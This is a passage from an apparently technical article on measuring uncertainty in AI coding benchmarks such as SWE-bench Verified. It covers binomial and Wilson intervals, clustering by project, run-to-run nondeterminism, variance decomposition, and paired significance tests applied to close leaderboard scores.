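Miller recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem for any benchmark with many tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that these intervals fail on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They tested this by simulation, where the true score is known. They drew 100 true scores evenly between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks). They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score.

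At 100 tasks, the symmetric 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and it did worse at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling tasks from the observed results, also contained the true score less than 95% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every size. The Bayesian method had an advantage because its prior matched the way Bowyer and colleagues had drawn the true scores. They therefore repeated the test with other distributions and with the true score fixed at values including 95%, and the symmetric interval still did badly on small benchmarks.

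These simulations stop at 100 tasks and mostly average over all possible scores, so they do not directly cover a score of 97% on a larger benchmark. The binomial distribution gives the exact answer if tasks are independent. The table uses it with a true score of 97%.

| Tasks | Expected failures | Standard error, in points | Coverage of symmetric 95% interval | Coverage of Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
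| 164 | 4.9 | 1.33 | 86.8% | 96.6% |
| 500 | 15 | 0.76 | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.54 | 93.5% | 94.9% |

With 164 tasks, the size of HumanEval, the symmetric interval misses the true score about 13% of the time instead of 5%. At 500 tasks it does about as well as it did in the simulations with 100 tasks, because at a score of 97% most of the information comes from the rare failures. At 1,000 tasks it misses only slightly more than 5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no cutoff, and they accept that the ordinary method works when its assumptions hold. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks, which seems right.

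For small gains, the number of tasks still matters much more than the choice of interval. Switching to the Wilson interval moves the ends of Opus 5's interval by 0.3 or 0.4 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, the standard error of one score would be 0.54 points, nearly as large as the gap between the two leaders.

### Tasks from the same project

All of these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 231 of the 500 tasks as coming from Django, 75 from the algebra library sympy and 44 from the documentation tool Sphinx. The remaining 150 come from nine other projects, with only one from Flask. A system that knows Django's code well has an advantage on nearly half the benchmark, so the 231 Django tasks provide less information about programming in general than 231 tasks from separate projects would.

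Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. It can be written as

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over projects of D²)

where D is the number of tasks that the system solved in a project minus the number expected from its overall score. If success on one task says nothing about others in the project, the positive and negative deviations tend to cancel within each project, and on average the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If tasks in a project succeed or fail together, D grows and so does the standard error.

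Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks, none of which tests coding. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, a factor of 3.05. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which presents 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured clustering on SWE-bench Verified using 129 public submissions with scores between 10% and 90%. For the median submission, differences between projects accounted for 3.4% of the variance in results. Much of this came from some projects having harder tasks, and the figure fell to 1.2% after Qiu adjusted for difficulty.

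These percentages look negligible, but large clusters magnify them. Survey statisticians use the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the share of variance between clusters and m is the cluster size. When clusters are unequal, m is the size of each task's project, averaged over all tasks, which is 129 for these 500 tasks. At ρ = 0.034 the design effect is 5.4, so the 500 tasks give about as much information as 93 independent ones. Opus 5's standard error rises from 0.76 to about 1.8 points, and its Wilson interval widens to 91.3% to 99.0%. At ρ = 0.012 the standard error is about 1.2 points. Both standard errors are rough, since Qiu's submissions all scored well below 97% and ρ may differ near the ceiling. They also apply only to one system's score. When two systems are compared on the same tasks, much of the effect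 cancels, because a project that is hard for both lowers both scores.

Whether to correct for clustering by project depends on the population the claim covers. If the claim is about further issues from the same 12 projects in the same proportions, the projects are fixed and clustering adds no noise. The correction is needed for a claim about Python projects in general, because the 12 are then a small sample of those projects. A company that wants to use a coding system on its own software needs this more general claim.

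Twelve projects are too few to estimate the correction well from one system's results. Suppose 7 of Opus 5's 15 failures were in Django and the other 8 were spread over seven projects. Nearly every project would then have about its expected number of failures, and the clustered standard error would be 0.17 points, less than a quarter of the ordinary one. Moving six of the failures between projects, so that 12 were in Django and 3 in sympy, would raise it to 1.12 points, more than six times as much.

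Qiu tested a similar method, a bootstrap that redraws whole projects, on subsets of 40 tasks. Its 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score 91% of the time when the tasks came from eight projects, 53% when they came from two, and never when they came from one, since one project can't show how much projects differ. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues had more success with a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate. With so few projects, though, the model's results depend more on the prior for how much those rates vary.

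Qiu takes ρ from other systems' published results on the same tasks and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With ρ from ten earlier submissions, the widened intervals for the 40-task subsets contained the full-benchmark score 94% to 95% of the time, even when all 40 tasks came from one project.

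## Noise from one run to the next

A second run of Claude Opus 5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same 500 tasks could easily solve a few more or fewer than the first, so one run of each may not show which system usually solves more.

### Why a system does not repeat itself

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the output repeatable.

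Even at temperature 0, a model's output often differs from one run to the next, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, since the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's probabilities come from very long sums, so a change in the order shifts them slightly, which can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so at temperature 0 it wrote a different word.

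Yuan and colleagues say the order of additions can change between identical requests because a graphics chip's many cores work in parallel and may finish in any order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from Thinking Machines Lab, gives a different explanation. The company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result every time. They trace the variation to how servers process several users' requests together in batches. The batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums, so a coding system's next step can depend on how many other people are using the server.

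Researchers asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for the same work from 26 seconds to 42.

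*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that full repeatability requires two measures. Fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, makes the sampling repeatable. Using calculations that do not depend on batch size prevents rounding differences between runs. A tester who reaches a model through its provider's servers cannot control the batches. Coding systems also run commands and read the results, so a command that times out in one run but finishes in another adds variation that neither measure removes.

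### How one word can change the result

A coding system may write thousands of tokens on one task, and each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, followed this process through two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to Django's Paginator class, which divides a long list into pages, so that a program could loop over those pages.

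The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the code's syntax, so it failed the task. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task. Later differences between the runs may also have contributed to the result.

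Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs and found that they typically first differed within the first 1% of the session. For one system, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0, so lowering the temperature delayed the difference but did not prevent it. They expect longer sessions to vary more because small differences have more steps to grow, but they did not test this separately.

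However, sessions that diverge often reach the same result. One of their systems solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five attempts and 76.2% in at least one. It never solved the remaining 23.8%, so all five attempts had the same outcome on about 73% of the tasks, and the run-to-run noise came from the other 27%.

### Sixty thousand sessions on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 sessions in total. The models were Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. The harnesses were nano-agent, a minimal program the researchers wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, which had more features.

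The table gives the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single run's score from the average.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
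| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The standard deviations range from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same system would differ by 0.6 points or more about four times in five. For these systems, a gap like the one between Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would therefore be almost no evidence of a real difference.

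Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the noise in any of the six pairings of model and harness. The standard deviation rose in four of them, but an estimate from ten runs is only accurate to within about a quarter in either direction, so some of those increases may be chance. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. A tester who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore lower a model's score without making it steadier.

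These systems scored between 16% and 64%, so their standard deviations do not apply directly to systems at 97%. Newer models still vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding systems on 32 web applications, includes three runs each of several recent models. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, whose grades differed by only 0.001. The paper acknowledges that three runs give a very rough estimate.

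Scores also vary between runs of a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding systems improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the predictions on a continuous scale. They ran each of six model-harness pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages.

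### Separating the two kinds of noise

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025, since revised), Wang splits the total variance into task-sampling and run-to-run variance, as Miller does, and estimates each from repeated runs. A single run cannot separate them because it gives only one 0 or 1 per task. A failure might mean that the system can never solve the task, or that it usually solves it but failed this time. K runs of N tasks give a table with N rows and K columns, where each row shows how consistent the system is on that task. If cᵢ is the number of runs that solved task i, the estimates are as follows.

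1. For each task, calculate cᵢ(K − cᵢ)/[K(K − 1)]. The average over all tasks is the run-to-run variance.
2. For each task, calculate the share of runs that solved it, cᵢ/K. Take the variance of these shares across tasks and subtract the run-to-run variance divided by K. The result is the task-sampling variance.

Suppose a system makes five runs at ten tasks, with these results:

| Number of tasks | Runs that solved each task | Share solved | Run-to-run variance of each task |
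|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts, so its score is 80%. The last column adds up to 0.80 over the ten tasks, so the run-to-run variance is 0.08. The variance of the shares is 0.096, and subtracting 0.08/5 from it leaves a task-sampling variance of 0.08. The two variances add up to 0.16, which equals p(1 − p) for a score of 80%.

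The standard error of a one-run score is √(0.08/10), or 8.9 points, for these ten tasks and √(0.16/10), or 12.6 points, for ten new ones.

**Why K needs a correction.** The subtraction in step 2 is necessary because the shares are noisy. A task with a 70% chance of success may show up as 0.6 or 0.8 after five runs, which makes the tasks look more different than they are. Adding tasks does not help, since every share has the same problem. Wang tested this on MATH-500 by estimating the task-sampling variance of the difference between two models from five answers per problem, drawn from a pool of 1,000 whose results served as the truth. Without the correction, the estimate was still typically off by about 70% with 2,000 resampled problems. The correction matters most for similar models, because their true task-sampling variance is small and the leftover noise can be much larger.

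A simpler way to measure run-to-run noise is to take the standard deviation of the K overall scores, as Bjarnason and colleagues did, but this uses little of the information in the table. In the ten-task example, the three inconsistent tasks failed five times in total across the five runs. If each run had one of those failures, every run would score 80% and the standard deviation would be zero. If one run had three of them and another had two, the scores would be 60%, 70%, 90%, 90% and 90%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The task-level estimate is 8.9 points in both cases.

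*SWE-Edit* (2026) reports a score of 72.0% on SWE-bench Verified with a standard deviation of 0.0, because all three runs happened to solve the same number of tasks. The runs may have solved different tasks, and a fourth could well have scored differently.

Wang compared the two methods in a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, where every result was a fair coin toss. The variance of the estimate from overall scores was about 500 times that of the task-level estimate, so its typical error was about 22 times as large. The task-level method has a smaller advantage when a system is nearly certain to solve most tasks, because only the uncertain tasks carry much information. It also assumes that luck is independent across tasks. If a server failure spoiled 20 tasks in the same run, the overall scores would reflect the effect, but the task-level estimate would understate it.

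### Estimating the noise at 97%

Estimating the noise in the Vals AI results from only a final score for each system requires a model of how a system's chance of success varies between tasks. Wang assumes that this chance follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the overall score. The distribution is U-shaped, so most tasks have a chance of success near 0 or near 1.

For any Beta(a, b) distribution, the average of x(1 − x) is ab/[(a + b)(a + b + 1)]. Here a is p and b is 1 − p, so a + b = 1 and the formula becomes

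run-to-run variance per task = p(1 − p)/2

The model thus attributes half of the total variance to the runs and half to the choice of tasks. On N tasks, the standard deviation of a one-run score is

√(p(1 − p)/(2N))

For 500 tasks and a score near 35%, the predicted standard deviation is 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues had three combinations close to that score, with standard deviations of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.7. Near 63% the prediction is again 1.5 points, and the observed values were 1.1 and 1.6. Across all 12 combinations, the root-mean-square prediction is 1.39 points and the observed figure is 1.37. The match is close on average, but the prediction was too high for nano-agent (1.4 points predicted, 1.1 observed) and too low for R2E-Gym (1.4 and 1.6).

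Other results suggest that stronger systems are more consistent from run to run than the model predicts. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the model predicts that all five attempts would succeed on 38% of tasks and at least one would succeed on 86%. The actual figures were 49.1% and 76.2%, so fewer tasks than predicted had a mix of successes and failures.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution*, ran their system five times on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 79.8%, 80.0%, 80.6%, 79.6% and 80.0%. The standard deviation was 0.37 points, while the model predicts 1.26. Five runs are few, but if the prediction were right, a standard deviation this low would occur only about once in 70 experiments. The system writes two candidate fixes for each task and picks one, which may make its scores vary less than those of most systems. But *SWE-Doctor*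 (2026) shows a similar pattern on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Three systems had standard deviations of 2.0, 2.2 and 3.4 points over five runs, while the model predicts about 5.

At 97% on 500 tasks, the formula gives run-to-run noise of 0.54 points, or 2.7 tasks. This is an extrapolation, since none of the repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified described here came from a system scoring above 81%. The real figure is probably lower. Wang found that the distribution becomes more sharply U-shaped as models improve, which leaves fewer tasks with uncertain outcomes. Some of the remaining failures may also be on tasks that no system can solve, which add no run-to-run noise. Up to 11 of Opus 5's 15 failures could be on such tasks. If all 11 were, applying the formula to the other 489 tasks would give 0.28 points. The noise could exceed 0.54 points if more tasks had uncertain outcomes, but if tasks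 are independent it could not exceed the ordinary standard error of 0.76 points.

The two systems attempt the same tasks, but the random variation in their scores is independent, so their run-to-run variances add. On these figures, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8 points, about as large as the observed gap of 0.6. Even if their true scores on these 500 tasks were exactly 97.0% and 96.4%, Opus 5 would finish level or behind 14% to 27% of the time if Vals AI ran both again.

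The same calculation applies to the gap between Vals AI's score for Opus 5 and the 96.0% that Anthropic reported as an average over five runs. If the true score were 96.0% in both tests, a difference of one point or more would occur about one time in seven under the Beta model. The gap could therefore be due to luck. Different test conditions could also explain it, and that explanation is more plausible if the real noise is lower than the model predicts.

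### What averaging removes

Averaging K runs divides the run-to-run variance by K but leaves the task-sampling variance unchanged. The standard error for a population of similar tasks is then

√[(task-sampling variance + run-to-run variance/K)/N]

The next table applies this to a score of 97% on 500 tasks, using the Beta model.

| Runs averaged | Standard error for these 500 tasks, in points | Standard error for similar tasks, in points |
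|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.54 |

Averaging five runs removes more than half of the uncertainty about a model's score on these 500 tasks, but less than a quarter of the uncertainty about its score on similar tasks. Lowering the temperature doesn't replace adding tasks either. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that the noise came mostly from run-to-run variation at a temperature of 0.8 and mostly from task sampling at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

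Averaging over runs helps more when comparing two systems on the same tasks, because much of the task-sampling noise then cancels. Wang found that run-to-run variation usually accounted for most of the remaining noise. In one SWE-bench Verified comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, the standard error from task sampling was about a sixth of the standard error from run-to-run variation.

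Some benchmarks now include repeated runs as standard. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) reports that DeepSWE scores four runs per task and that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five. Repeated runs are useful only if the error bars fit the claim being made. Wang criticises an earlier Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals on run-to-run noise alone, which makes them too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general.

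An average over runs also measures only how often a single attempt succeeds, and people may not rely on a single attempt. Wang gives an example in which one model answers every question correctly 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. If users take the most common of many answers (majority voting), both models reach 100%. Majority voting works for numerical answers because a program can easily tell when two are the same. It is harder to apply to code, where two correct fixes may look different.

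For code, a more practical method is to make several attempts and use a verifier, such as a set of tests, to pick one that works. This can reverse a ranking. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each task, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. B averages 50% and A averages 10%, but with a reliable verifier and enough attempts, A eventually solves every task while B still solves only half. A developer who raises a model's average by making it more consistent could lose some of the variety that lets repeated attempts succeed.

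Enough runs will make any consistent difference on a fixed set of tasks statistically significant, just as enough flips will reveal a very slight bias in a coin. In Wang's example, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. A single run of each cannot separate them, but a very large number of runs can. Whether one extra success in 100 attempts is worth paying for is a separate question that depends on the price of each attempt and the cost of a failure.

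## Testing two systems on the same tasks

The unpaired interval for the gap between Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, −1.6 to +2.8 points, does not account for both systems having attempted the same 500 tasks. A paired comparison uses the difference between their results on each task, which removes the noise from tasks that are hard for both.

### Why shared failures cancel

Suppose one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's. The second student may be better, or last year's exam may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, the 10-point gap would be stronger evidence, because a hard question would cost both of them. Wang gives this example to explain the formula for the variance of a difference:

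Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Here A is 1 if the first system solves a task and 0 if it fails, and B is defined the same way for the second system. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the systems tend to fail on the same tasks. It equals the share of tasks that both systems fail, minus the share they would both fail if their failures were unrelated.

Opus 5 failed 3.0% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 3.6%. If their failures were independent, both would fail the same task about 0.1% of the time, or on half a task in 500. The Vals AI table does not list results for each task, but its difficulty bands show that the systems share at most 11 failures. If they share all 11, the covariance is 0.021, and pairing reduces the standard error of the gap from 1.13 points to 0.66. Pairing does not reduce the standard error if they share none, because the covariance is then slightly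 negative.

Miller calls the reduction "free" because it needs no extra runs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons among five small language models on four tests. The unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one to detect the same gap, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39.

The paired standard error depends on which two systems are compared, so a ranking cannot show it as one error bar per system. Two versions of the same model may pass and fail nearly all the same tasks, while each may differ from an unrelated model on dozens.

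### Counting wins and losses

A discordant task is one that only one of the two systems solves. It is a win if the first system solves it and a loss if the second does. With b wins and c losses on a benchmark of n tasks, the gap between the scores is (b − c)/n. The next table shows what the Vals AI results imply, with Opus 5 as the first system.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro solved | DeepSeek V4 Pro failed | Total |
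|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 solved | 467 to 478 | b = 7 to 18 | 485 |
| Opus 5 failed | c = 4 to 15 | 0 to 11 | 15 |
| Total | 482 | 18 | 500 |

The lower limits for b and c follow from the difficulty bands, as shown earlier, and the upper limits apply if the systems never fail the same task.

If the two systems are equally good, each discordant task is as likely to be a win as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as the wins and losses did. With m = b + c, and c as the smaller count,

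p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, c)] / 2^m

If b and c are equal, p is 1. This is the sign test, or the exact McNemar test when each task is either solved or not solved.

*GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding systems on 110 tasks in a game engine, lists the wins and losses for every pair of systems. GPT-5.5 at its "high" reasoning setting had nine wins and eight losses against the same model at "xhigh", a gap of one task, or 0.9 points. The p-value is 1.0 because 17 tasks cannot split more evenly. Claude Fable 5 had 21 wins and 8 losses against GPT-5.5 at "high", a gap of almost 12 points with a p-value of 0.024.

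### At least six wins

For a gain of a given size, the strongest possible evidence is a set of wins with no losses. A fair coin comes up heads k times in a row with probability (1/2)^k, and tails k times in a row with the same probability. The two-sided p-value for k wins and no losses is therefore

p = 2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1 − k)

If one system wins every task on which the two results differ, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625 for five wins and 0.031 for six, so a system needs at least six wins for p to fall below 0.05. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, six wins with no losses are a gain of 1.2 points. A single-run gain of under one point is a net gain of at most four tasks, for which the lowest possible p-value is 0.125.

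When the new system fails tasks that the old one solved, it needs more wins to show that its gain is unlikely to be chance. Each loss takes an extra win to offset, and the same net gain is more likely to arise by chance when the two systems' results differ on more tasks.

| Losses | Fewest wins for p below 0.05 | Gain in tasks | Points on 500 tasks | Points on 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
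| 1 | 8 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

If each system has made one run at SWE-bench Verified, no gain of under one point can be significant at the usual threshold, whichever tasks produced it. A one-sided test, which counts only results in favor of the system the tester expected to win, halves the p-value but still requires a gain of at least five tasks, which is one point.

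Six wins amount to less than one point only on a benchmark with more than 600 tasks. On the public set of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, a net gain of seven is 0.96 points. That gain would be significant with eight wins and one loss (p = 0.039), but not with nine wins and two losses (p = 0.065). Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 on that benchmark appears to be seven tasks. It would be significant only if the two models' results differed on at most nine tasks, which is very unlikely for models that each solve fewer than half of them.

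In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared neighboring submissions among the top thirty on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and found that a median of 61 of the 500 tasks were solved by only one of the two. At the same rate, the two Claude models would differ on about 89 tasks. If one model solved 48 of those and the other solved 41, the p-value would be about 0.5.

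The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, so a gain of under one point can be as many as 22 tasks. A 22-task gain would be statistically significant if the two systems had different results on no more than about 110 tasks, which is possible for two versions of the same system.

### The paired standard error, and where it misleads

Testers often use a normal approximation instead of the exact test. Score each task +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is (b − c)/n, and the mean of their squares is (b + c)/n. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance, and dividing by n and taking the square root gives

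paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The second term under the root is tiny for close systems, so the z-score is approximately

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The approximate McNemar test works well when there are many discordant tasks, meaning tasks that only one of the two systems solves, but fails when there are few. For four wins and no losses, z is 2 and the approximate p-value is 0.046, which would count as significant, but the exact p-value is 0.125.

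In the Vals AI results, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had four wins over Opus 5 and no losses on one-to-four-hour tasks. If two equally good systems disagreed on four tasks, one of them would win all four one time in eight. The approximate test would still lead us to conclude that DeepSeek V4 Pro is better at long tasks.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against ever using the exact test. The paper calculates how often each version of the test finds a difference between two equal groups, across 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs), success rate and similarity between the paired results. The exact test gave a false alarm in 2.0% of cases on average, against an intended limit of 5%, so it misses real differences that a less cautious test would find. The approximate test averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 5.4%.

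The low error rates reported for the approximate test are averages over different numbers of disagreements. Suppose the number of tasks on which two equal systems disagree follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of five. The approximate test would then wrongly find a difference in about 4.6% of all comparisons, but in 12.5% of those with exactly four disagreements. If a comparison is known to have four disagreements, the relevant error rate is 12.5%.

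Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every case. For k wins and no losses, the mid-p value is 2^(−k). Four wins give 0.0625 and five give 0.031, so the test lowers the minimum for significance from six wins to five. Five wins on SWE-bench Verified are one point, so a smaller gain still cannot reach significance.

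### Shuffling labels and redrawing tasks

A permutation test assumes that the systems' names are interchangeable. It swaps their results on a random selection of tasks, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the gap is at least as large as the observed gap, in either direction.

Swapping the two systems' results on a task changes nothing if they agree, and turns a win into a loss or a loss into a win if they differ. With seven wins and four losses, there are 2^11, or 2,048, ways to assign the 11 discordant tasks. In 1,124 of them, one system leads by three or more tasks, so p is 0.55. The exact sign test gives the same p-value, as it always does when every result is 0 or 1. The permutation test is more useful for other kinds of score, such as averages over several runs.

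The paired bootstrap randomly draws 500 tasks from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps both systems' results for each task together. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of the gap between the two systems' scores, and the middle 95% of that distribution serves as a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the difference counts as statistically significant.

Wang shows that this bootstrap has the same variance as the one used in the paired standard error, and that both methods give nearly the same answer as the sign test when there are many discordant tasks. Kotawala checked this in simulations with 500 tasks and scores of 50%, 70% and 90%. The false alarm rates of the exact, approximate, mid-p and bootstrap tests were all within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. When the true difference was large enough that a test should detect it 80% of the time, the exact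 test typically detected it 76% of the time and the other three 79%.

Tests that usually agree can still give p-values on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points. Kotawala calculated a p-value of 0.049 with the approximate test and 0.054 with the exact one. These p-values are practically the same evidence, and a developer who reported only the one below 0.05 would overstate it.

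The bootstrap is weak near the ceiling because it can't draw a loss that the original results don't contain. With four wins and no losses in 500 tasks, only 1.8% of resamples leave out all four wins. The interval cuts off 2.5% at each end, so it excludes zero and repeats the approximate test's mistake. In simulated paired comparisons with few tasks, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from both the bootstrap and the normal approximation contained the true difference too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian model that allows for the correlation between the two systems' results.

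### The verdict on 97.0% and 96.4%

The exact p-value for Opus 5's lead is 0.55 if it had seven wins and four losses, and 0.73 if it had 18 wins and 15 losses. All other possible counts give values in between. Two equally good systems with the same number of disagreements would finish at least three tasks apart more than half the time. With only four losses, Opus 5 would have needed 13 wins and a score of 98.2% for its lead to be significant at the 0.05 level.

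Wang's results suggest a likelier value within that range. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, for pairs with similar scores, the paired variance usually followed a simple rule:

Var(A − B) ≈ p(1 − p)

The rule puts the variance of the difference at about p(1 − p), where p is the score. This is about the same as the variance of a single system's results. For equally good systems, the rule implies a correlation of 0.5 between their results. The rule follows from the Beta model described earlier. If both systems have the same chance of success on each task, each contributes a run-to-run variance of p(1 − p)/2, and the two add up to p(1 − p).

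At these scores, the rule predicts about 15 or 16 discordant tasks in 500. The gap is three tasks, so the number of discordant tasks must be odd, and 15 would mean nine wins and six losses. The p-value is then 0.61 and the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −0.9 to +2.1 points.

The rule gives only a rough estimate. For scores like those of the top thirty submissions that Liu and colleagues studied, it predicts 82 to 104 discordant tasks between neighboring submissions, but the observed median was 61. If Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are also more alike than the rule implies, the true count is closer to 11. The interval would then be −0.7 to +1.9 points, which still includes zero.

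The interval also includes leads large enough to matter, so the result does not show that the systems are equal. A simple Bayesian calculation can estimate the chance that Opus 5 wins discordant tasks more often than it loses them. If every possible share of wins among these tasks was equally plausible before the test, that chance is 81% after seven wins and four losses. After 18 wins and 15 losses, it is 70%, the same as in the unpaired calculation.

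This kind of result is normal at the top of the leaderboard. Liu and colleagues applied the exact test to all 29 pairs of neighbors in their top thirty and found no significant difference. The smallest p-value was 0.545. The top two systems each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other failed. Systems up to five places apart did not differ significantly either.

On the original 2,294 tasks, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighboring pairs. The submissions scored from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the median gap between neighbors was 42 tasks. The test can therefore detect large enough differences on this type of benchmark.

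**Wins from the same project.** These tests also assume that tasks are independent, which tasks from the same project may not be. Pairing removes much of the effect of some projects being harder than others, but not the effect of one system being especially good at a particular project. If all of Opus 5's wins came from Django, they would be weak evidence that it is better on other software.

Kotawala found large effects of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Accounting for subjects multiplied the variance of the score difference by a median of 1.88 across the nine pairs of neighboring systems in the top ten. One pair was 6.6 points apart, mainly because of certain subjects, and its variance rose by a factor of 31.5.

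*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), which compares coding results under two conditions, checks for this problem by averaging the differences within each project and then applying the sign test to the project averages. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 12 projects, at least six must favor one system for the p-value to fall below 0.05, and six is enough only if no project favors the other system.

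### Several runs of each system

With repeated runs, a task is no longer simply a win, a loss or a tie. One system may solve it in four runs out of five and the other in three. The usual method is to calculate each system's share of successful runs on the task, subtract one from the other, and test whether the mean of these differences is zero. If dᵢ is the difference on task i, then

z = mean of dᵢ / (standard deviation of dᵢ / √n)

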